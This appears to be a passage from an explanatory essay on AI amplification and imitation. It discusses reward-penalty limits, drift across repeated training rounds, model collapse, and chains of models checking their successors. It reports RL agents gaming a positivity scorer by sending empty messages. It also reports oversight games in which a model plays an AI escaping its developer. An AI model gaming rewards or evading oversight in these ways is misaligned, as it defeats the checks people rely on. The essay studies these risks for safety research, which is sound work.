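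If every node in the running tree passes on the most gripping of its ten replies, the top node receives the most gripping of 1,000. This is the same selection as in the third row of the table, although no node compares more than ten replies. In the ten-level tree, the selected reply would come from about a billion bottom nodes. A reply that each of them gives one time in a million would appear about 1,000 times, and would almost certainly reach the top if nodes always found it the most gripping. A tree that only adds numbers avoids this problem, because its nodes don't have to choose which arguments to pass on, as they would if they were weighing arguments.

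### Staying close to a model of the adjuster

Developers can also train an imitator to earn a reward, with a penalty for diverging from its original behaviour. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that this penalty may not restrain a capable optimizer even if the demonstrator is perfectly trustworthy. The penalty only keeps the optimizer close to a model of the demonstrator, which may behave differently from her.

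Suppose the real adjuster would never forge a document, but her imitator gives forgery a probability of one in 1,000. The adjuster's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001 nats. A policy that forges one document in 1,000 has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the adjuster, because it does something she never does.

More data would not necessarily solve this. The main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and halves a model's starting weight for each extra bit of program length. For every model of the adjuster, there is a rival that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, such as the first claim dated 2030. From then on, the rival pursues a nearly maximal reward. Records made before 2030 cannot distinguish the two. The rival's program is longer by at most

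Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

bits. K is the length of the shortest program that computes or recognizes something, U is the reward function and E is the new event. The third term covers the product of v, the level of reward that the rival aims for, and ξ, the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The small constant d covers the code for planning.

Together, these rivals hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. An optimizer can therefore wait for the event and then act as they would, with a total divergence of at most Δ bits (about 0.7Δ nats), however long it continues afterwards.

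The formula does not include the number of recordings. More recordings help only by covering more of the simple events, so that the next new event takes a longer program to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

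Nobody can build this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. Mixtral wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. Over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), the researchers limited the agent's total divergence from Mixtral to 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four others. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn much reward.

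The agents, playing the teacher, learned to send empty messages. These tended to produce empty replies, which the program scored as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The first few empty messages accounted for much of the divergence from Mixtral. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more empty messages, so continuing to send them added little divergence. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more empty replies.

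A policy that reproduced only one in every 22,000 of Mixtral's conversations would diverge from Mixtral by about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it rated the original Mixtral above the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time and above the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time.

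A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and Mixtral is far weaker than current models. The theorem's proof also relies on a policy being simple because it earns nearly the maximum reward, which the experiment did not test. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agents had less divergence available per token, yet silence was as common as in shorter conversations at 10 nats and more common at 20. An operator should therefore limit the total divergence, not just the average per token. If a copy diverges by 0.001 nats per working day, the figure used earlier for the adjusters, it reaches 10 nats after 10,000 working days, which take 100 calendar days at 100 times human speed.

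To close the gap between the model and the person, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty against the cautious imitator that asks for help when unsure. As long as the true model stays in this imitator's top set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the adjuster would. An optimizer within b nats of the imitator is therefore also within b nats of the adjuster. Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator, and the optimizer would sometimes have to stop and ask for help.

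The remedy would not fix the problem in the last column of the table, because the optimizer could still use 5.9 nats to raise the chance of one of her rare acts from one in a million to 48%. Acts she would never commit would remain impossible, as they are for the cautious imitator alone.

### Whether people can split hard problems

Ought ran some of the experiments that Christiano hoped would settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky. They test what Ought calls factored cognition, in which many people each do a small and mostly independent part of a larger piece of thinking. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) describes only informal tests in which a single person used Mosaic, its web app for splitting questions into a tree. Someone who answers every question in the tree remembers the others, so these tests could not show how much worse the work gets when each person sees only their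 own part. Ought planned to have a manager distribute the tasks among about five participants and compare the results with one person's work.

Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes an app called Relay, which did not require people to use a tree of questions and answers, because Ought wanted to see how they would divide the work themselves. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a guide to the project, also lists an experiment in which programmers collaborated on mathematical programming puzzles like those in Project Euler.

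A similar experiment with mathematics was inconclusive. According to *solving math problems by relay*, the groups struggled, but the organisers couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused this. One organiser still found the experiment useful for learning how to design software and strategies for such work, and compared the participants' situation to returning to a project after a week away.

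Failures of this kind are weak evidence about how large trees would perform. Ought considered very hard tasks, such as having people with limited time solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. Success would have been impressive evidence for the idea, but failure would not refute it, because a tree with a billion nodes might succeed where a few dozen people could not. That makes Yudkowsky's example almost impossible to test with human participants.

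Language models make larger tests affordable. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets. EleutherAI's *factored cognition* compares solving them in several steps with giving the answer directly:

| Depth of nesting | Correct in several steps | Correct directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% |
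| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% |

Splitting the problem made a correct answer about four times as likely at depth one and nearly eleven times at depth three. Yet more than four-fifths of the answers at depth three were wrong, because a mistake at any step ruins the answer. Newer models make far fewer mistakes, and MAKER, the voting system described earlier, completed a million steps without one. But we know from the start how to split up nested arithmetic, and Yudkowsky doubted that a tree could find the right steps for a problem that none of its workers understood.

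Wentworth thought existing organisations offered much more evidence than new experiments could. Production lines split work successfully, and so do competitive markets with many interchangeable products. But using a tree to make AI safe would mean splitting nearly every part of the problem, then splitting the resulting pieces again, and a single piece that people can't split could ruin the result. If the job has 100 essential parts and each has an independent 99% chance of splitting well, the chance that they all do is about 37%.

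Wei Dai replied that a tree of copies lacks the main cause of trouble in real organisations, which is that employees have different interests. Economists use these differences to explain many inefficiencies and even why large firms exist. A tree also has almost unlimited labour, so it could use far more coordinators than any company. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing. He blamed much of the trouble on the difficulty of working out which contributions had helped.

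Another reader supported him with a story about a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates often spent hours a week negotiating what each of them could do. Then they agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid a dollar per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, and most of the negotiating stopped. The housemates had trusted one another to report their risks honestly, but had lacked a quick way to find out how bad one person's plans would be for the others. Wei Dai agreed that finding such things out takes work, but thought a tree would have labour to spare. He remained sceptical of trees for other reasons.

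One participant in the discussion suggested devoting 90% or even 99% of the tree's work to incentives, surveillance and training in good reasoning. Wentworth thought those problems were about as hard as making AI safe. He also expected some bad habits to survive even among people with a common goal. People reflexively leave out evidence against their own answers, and an answer without its counterevidence is more likely to be passed up the tree. If nodes could run experiments, he expected them to avoid tests that might prove them wrong and to blame failures on someone else's sub-question. A faithful imitator would have the same habits, so the company would need someone other than the answering node, preferably not a copy of it, to choose the tests.

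## Following drift over repeated rounds

An insurance company that wanted a large tree would have to build it in stages, training each new model to do the work of the adjuster and her assistants. The running tree takes four rounds of this training, and the ten-level tree takes ten. In every round after the first, the adjuster works with help from earlier models, so earlier errors can carry over into later training.

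Drift is a gradual change in values, beliefs or content as people or models pass work along or repeat a procedure. Some of it comes from copying errors, which make each new model slightly different from the group it learned to predict. More accurate training would reduce these errors, but even perfect imitators would drift, because people change what they pass on and a perfect imitator would change it in the same way.

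### How errors add up

Let e(n) be the share of decisions in which the model departs from the adjuster's original standards after n rounds. At 0 it has kept all of them, and at 1 it has kept none. A simple model of repetition is

e(n+1) = a × e(n) + d

where d is the new error that each round adds, and a shows what a round does to old error. If a is below 1, each round repairs some of the old error. If a is above 1, each round magnifies it. With d = 0.01 and no error at the start, the model gives these results:

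| Round | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.040 | 0.081 |
| 7 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.322 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 1.133 |

When a is below 1, the error settles at d/(1 − a), which is 0.02 for a = 0.5. When a is 1.5, the error passes 1 in round ten. The error is a share and cannot exceed 1, so the equation no longer holds by then, and none of the adjuster's standards remain.

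More accurate training lowers d. If a is 0.5, cutting d to a tenth also cuts the final error to a tenth, but if a is 1.5, this only delays the breakdown from round 10 to round 16. Knowing a is therefore more urgent than knowing d for an operator who plans many rounds.

The rate of rare, seriously harmful acts can drift without affecting these figures. If each round raised the one-in-a-million daily rate by half, it would reach 58 in a million after ten rounds. The workforce of 1,000 fast copies would then commit nearly six such acts per calendar day instead of one every ten days, while a test of ordinary decisions would show almost no change.

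### Go has rules and reflection does not

In practice, a depends mostly on whether something outside the system can show that the system is wrong. Yudkowsky illustrated this with two ways of training a program to play the board game Go.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. The search found better moves than the network would choose alone. Developers can train the network to predict those moves, use the improved network to guide a new search, and repeat. Christiano saw this as a model for amplification. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who has won, so a network that comes to favour bad moves will lose games, and training will correct it.

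Yudkowsky then imagined a game-playing network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the first network from there for another 200, and trains the second to jump to that state too. Nobody ever scores a game, so if the first network's choice of moves stops improving or drifts away from good play, nothing in the procedure can reveal it. Yudkowsky thought amplification had the same problem, because the only standard it keeps from round to round is the judgement of the agents it starts with.

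Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he believes people will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has only a short time to think.

His reply is convincing for questions where people eventually discover mistakes. A faulty proof fails when someone checks it, and a garage that bills for parts it never bought has no receipts for them. The reply is less convincing for a question such as how generous an insurer should be to flood victims who forgot to renew their policies. People might converge on an answer after long reflection, but the answer could depend on who was reflecting and how they passed on their thoughts.

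A commenter on Christiano's 2018 prize contest proposed weakening the judge in AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and watching whether training became unstable. AlphaZero's games are judged by a fixed calculation that uses the whole board, never makes a mistake and cannot be influenced by the network. A human overseer has none of these advantages. The experiment would weaken them one at a time, for example by letting the network choose which part of the board the judge is given. This would measure *a* almost directly.

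### Perfect imitators and the chains they form

If every imitator is perfect, a chain of imitators behaves like a chain of real people, in which each adjuster reads her predecessor's notes, works for a day and leaves notes for the next. We should therefore compare the imitators with that chain of people, not with the first adjuster alone, and ask how work changes as it passes along the chain.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied repeated rounds of copying among ideal learners. Each learner starts with the same prior, a set of beliefs about how likely each possible language is before hearing any sentences. The learner hears some sentences from its predecessor, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random in proportion to the updated beliefs, and produces sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish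 proved that the chance of a late learner speaking a given language approaches that language's prior probability, regardless of what the first learner heard.

Their example with two languages works just as well with two readings of an insurance policy, one strict and one lenient. Suppose an adjuster who reads a strict predecessor's notes has a 2% chance of coming away lenient, while one who reads a lenient predecessor's notes has a 1% chance of coming away strict. If e(n) is the chance that the nth adjuster is lenient, then

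e(n+1) = 0.97 × e(n) + 0.02

This is the model of repetition with a = 0.97 and d = 0.02. Since a is below 1, the chain settles, at a two-thirds chance that an adjuster is lenient, even if the company started it on the strict reading. From that strict start, the chance is 17.5% after ten rounds and 63% after a hundred. If everyone were careful enough to cut the chances of misreading tenfold, to 0.2% and 0.1%, the chain would take about ten times as long to reach the same two-thirds. A chain with a below 1 is therefore stable but not necessarily safe, since in this example it drifts towards the reading that adjusters are already inclined to believe.

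Even mild inclinations in the company's adjuster could matter. Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners always choose the most probable language, instead of picking in proportion to their beliefs, the outcome depends on how much information passes between them as well as on their biases. According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, transmission often amplifies weak biases, sometimes into rules with almost no exceptions. A slight preference for quick settlements, too weak to notice in any one decision, could then determine the outcome of a long chain of copies.

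Experiments show similar effects in people. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites one from 2007 as confirming the prediction about priors. In that experiment, 288 students formed 32 chains of nine. Each student learned from 50 examples to predict the height of one bar from the width of another. The student's predictions for a set of test bars then became the next student's examples. The first student in each chain learned from a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. In 28 of the 32 chains, the students' predictions came to form a rising line, usually within a few generations, and three chains settled on a falling line.

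None of these students had a reason to mislead anyone, and the computer corrected their mistakes during training. The original relationship still disappeared, because each student filled gaps in the evidence with the same expectation. *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* applied the method to colour naming. The experiments show that honest and careful people can lose the content of a message within a few steps. However, judging bars and colours is very different from moral judgement, and an adjuster who can consult the original policy has more information than 50 examples provide.

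### The telephone game with language models

With language models, researchers can study chains in which every link is exactly the same model, which rules out training errors as a cause of drift. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text written by a human, passed its output to a fresh instance with the same instructions, and continued for 50 steps. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks (rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it or continuing it), and ran five chains for each combination, or 1,800 in total. They measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long each text was.

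For every combination of model, task and property, they fitted a line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final value = I + s × initial value

This has the same form as the model of repetition, with 50 steps counted as one round. In every case s was between −1 and 1, so the values converge to I/(1 − s), whatever the starting text. If s were 0.2, for example, two texts that began ten points apart would be two points apart after one round.

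The pull was weakest when models rephrased a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they took inspiration from it and strongest when they continued it. This suggests that a tree whose nodes answer narrow questions should drift less than one whose nodes write essays. Toxicity had the strongest pull of the four properties and quickly fell to nearly zero, so a chain can also drift towards something its operator wants.

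The first step of a chain was a poor guide to later steps. In one comparison, Mistral-7B produced less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's text was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's. However, Perez and colleagues could use a chain's first ten steps to predict fairly well where it would be after 50. The models they tested are now old and mostly small, and the experiment measured features of the writing rather than the values behind it.

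Drift also depends on how much information each learner can pass on. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) calculates the accuracy of a chain of ideal learners, each of which makes one observation of its own and receives a limited amount of information from its predecessor. Accuracy after 20 generations does not rise in proportion to that limit, so a company that doubles the length of its adjusters' notes cannot assume that drift will halve.

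### When each model learns from the last

In amplification, the answers from one round also become training data for the next, which adds copying errors. Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this danger in 2024, calling it model collapse. When models train on the output of earlier models, rare content disappears, variety declines and the output degenerates.

Sampling alone can cause some of this drift. Suppose an imitator exactly reproduces the frequencies in its records, and each round trains on 10,000 decisions by the previous model. If the adjuster reports a colleague for misconduct in one decision out of 10,000, there is about a 37% chance that the first such batch contains no reports. The new model would then never make one, and neither would its successors. If only chance changes the frequency of reporting, the habit eventually either disappears or appears in every decision.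 The probability that it appears in every decision equals its original frequency, one in 10,000.

The same reasoning applies to harmful habits. An act that the adjuster commits one time in a million would almost certainly vanish from the chain, but there would be a one-in-a-million chance that the final model committed it every time. Sampling errors therefore leave the average risk unchanged but concentrate it in a few disastrous chains. They are a bigger problem for a safety case that depends on the adjuster's rare acts of courage, because those acts would almost certainly disappear.

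Guo and colleagues studied what such training does to language. They ran ten generations using Llama 2 and Mistral, two models with about seven billion parameters each. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Among other things, they measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures, with higher scores being better. The score rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the first generation learned from artificially regular text, the score began at 0.52, reached 0.54 in the third and then fell to 0.33.

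A company that tested its model after three rounds would have concluded that repetition was improving the model. If the company had stopped testing because those results looked good, it would have missed the later decline.

Guo and colleagues then tried discarding 30% of the passages in each generation. Discarding them at random did not preserve the structure of the language. The structure survived when a larger model scored the passages on tasks such as answering questions from them, and the researchers kept the best 70%. Like the rules of Go for AlphaGo, these tasks provided a standard that did not come from the previous generation. But the scores measured whether a passage conveys its content, and a dishonest passage can do that too. Nobody has an equally simple score for whether a model still has the adjuster's values.

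### Long chains of delegated work

More recent models also lose content when they repeatedly work on the same material. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, genealogy and crystallography. Each edit was paired with a second edit that reversed it, so a perfect editor would restore the original document. In one case, a model had to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order in a fresh session. Each test chained ten such pairs, or 20 edits, and a program measured how much of the original content survived.

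| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

On average, the 19 models had lost half of the content by the end, mostly through a few severe errors rather than many small ones. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading files and running code, but this did not help, although the set-up was basic. Python files were the exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved them almost perfectly. Code has strict rules, and models learn from a lot of it.

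The last two rows of the table confirm that short tests can mislead. Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 were practically equal after two edits, but one ended with 64% of the content intact and the other with 48%.

The losses also slowed. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 percentage points in the first pair of edits and only 0.6 in the last. A likely explanation is that the most fragile content was lost first and that the tests often had to reuse the same edits. In the model of repetition, the slowdown alone would suggest a value of a below 1, but no session could repair earlier damage by consulting the original, because none ever saw it. An operator who sees drift level off should therefore check whether the system is correcting its errors or has already lost its most fragile content.

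Laban and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show whether a faithful imitator of a careful clerk would do better. Real clerks would probably keep the original document and compare their work with it. The company's copies, which restart every day and hand their work on through notes, could do the same if the company saved the originals and gave the copies time to check them.

### Whether each model can check the next

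Many people who expect repeated training to stay safe rely on the argument that each model can check the next. Suppose the current model is trustworthy. Its successor is only slightly more capable, and less capable for most of its training, so the current model can supervise it and catch anything that goes wrong. The successor is then trustworthy too and can check the model after it. If this works at every step, people only have to verify the first model themselves.

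Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to quantify this by having language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent. In one, the opponent hides a flaw in a computer program and the guard inspects the code. In another, the opponent plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it. The other two are the party game Mafia and a debate that the guard judges. They used the results to estimate how the chance of winning depends on each side's general ability, which they measured using Elo, the rating system used in chess.

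They then calculated what happens when a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which goes on to check the next. Every check must succeed, so the overall chance of success is

p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n)

where p(k) is the chance that check k succeeds. The target was a model 400 points above the first guard, a gap at which the stronger chess player would be expected to take about ten points out of eleven. Even with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 9.4% for the escape game, 10.0% for hidden flaws, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for debate. A judge who tossed a coin would be right in half of the debates.

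Intermediate steps can help a great deal if guards usually beat opponents of equal ability, because the steps replace one contest the guard would lose with several it would probably win. If guards usually lose to such opponents, intermediate steps do not help, and checking the final model directly gives the best odds.

These figures are pessimistic for imitators, because every opponent in the games is trying to win. A successor that has learned to predict the adjuster and her assistants may not be trying to escape anything. Suppose each successor has a 1% chance of being dangerous and each check misses half of the dangerous ones. Then the chance that a dangerous model gets through within ten rounds is about 5%. Christiano's plan also leaves the checking to a group that should be more capable than the model it inspects.

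However, multiplying the chances assumes that the checks are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between steps could make errors accumulate or shrink. There is a strong reason to expect dependence in a chain of imitators, because each checker helped produce the training data for the model it checks, and that model has probably inherited any blind spots the checker has.

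The argument is also weaker when drift is gradual. Suppose each model approves its successor if the two disagree on no more than 1% of decisions. Every successor could pass, yet the tenth model could disagree with the adjuster on 10% of decisions and the hundredth on all of them. Checking against the previous model limits d, the new error in one round, but detecting errors that the previous model already has would require a comparison with something that doesn't change.

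It is also unclear whether each step is small, because the answer depends on the scale used. In the running example's tree, each model replaces about ten times as many nodes as the last. These steps are about equal on a logarithmic scale, but the number of nodes whose work the checker has to judge grows by 10, then 100, then 1,000. Researchers who debate the checking argument disagree about ordinary language models for the same reason. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially, while their scores on some other scales have risen almost linearly.

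Existing tests cover only parts of the argument. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reviews research in which weaker models supervise the training of stronger ones, and notes that the benefits increase when the supervision proceeds in stages. This gives some reason to hope that capable models can learn the right lesson from a weaker supervisor, but it does not show that the supervisor would recognize a model with bad aims.

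Supporters also cite a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people helped by a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Critics reply that the two had complementary strengths. In one task, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story that would take at least 15 minutes to read. The model had access to the whole story, but the people were better at judging what a passage meant. The advantage of combining them would shrink or vanish with a model that was better at everything.

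A more direct test would be to plant a known flaw in one model, train several successors in turn, and see whether any checker in the chain reports it. Researchers would need to test both flaws that appear all at once and flaws that grow slowly, because the checking argument is weakest for slow ones.

### Noticing drift and limiting it

Before the first round, the company can ask its real adjuster to decide a few thousand varied cases, then lock her answers away. After each round, it compares the new model's decisions with her answers instead of with the previous model's decisions. Two thousand cases are enough to reveal a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. They would still miss rare harmful acts, so the set also needs staged emergencies, bribes and threats. Nobody should train on these cases or use them to choose between models, since the models would then get better at the test without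 necessarily keeping the adjuster's standards.

Besides changes in average scores, warning signs include answers that become more alike from round to round and a fall in the number of refusals, objections and reports of misconduct, because rare behaviour tends to disappear first. The company could also run a test chain before relying on one. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses iterated learning to find out what a model believes before it sees any evidence. Similarly, the company could start one chain of imitators from the strict reading of a policy and another from the lenient reading. If both end up lenient, its imitator tends to drift towards leniency. The method is exact only for ideal Bayesian learners, which neural networks are not.

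Fresh human data can reduce a itself. If a share f of each round's training data comes from people whom no model has influenced, and old errors shrink in proportion, the model of repetition becomes

e(n+1) = (1 − f) × a × e(n) + d

With a = 1.5, the company would need more than a third of the data to be fresh to keep errors from growing without limit. If half were fresh, the errors would settle at 0.04. The adjuster also becomes a less suitable source of fresh data over the years, because she spends them reading what the models write. The larger difficulty is that later rounds are meant to answer questions that no unaided person can answer. Fresh data can therefore keep a model's honesty and manners from drifting on ordinary questions, but little is available for the hardest ones.

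More evidence in each round also helps. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) shows that ideal learners can preserve a message forever if each generation trains slightly longer than the last. Suppose the first adjuster in a chain has a 1% chance of misreading the policy, and every ten extra examples cut that chance to a tenth. The thousandth adjuster would need only 60 more examples than the first to keep the total chance of a misreading below 2%, however long the chain continued on the same schedule. This works for a fixed message, such as the wording of a policy, but amplification keeps moving on to new questions.

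The company can also use fewer rounds. With a = 1.5 and d = 0.01, none of the adjuster's standards would survive the ten rounds needed for the ten-level tree. With 1,000 assistants at each node instead of ten, a tree of about the same size needs only four rounds, and the error would be about 8% if a and d stayed the same. But the adjuster would have to read up to 1,000 replies for every training example. At a minute per reply, that would take her up to two working days.
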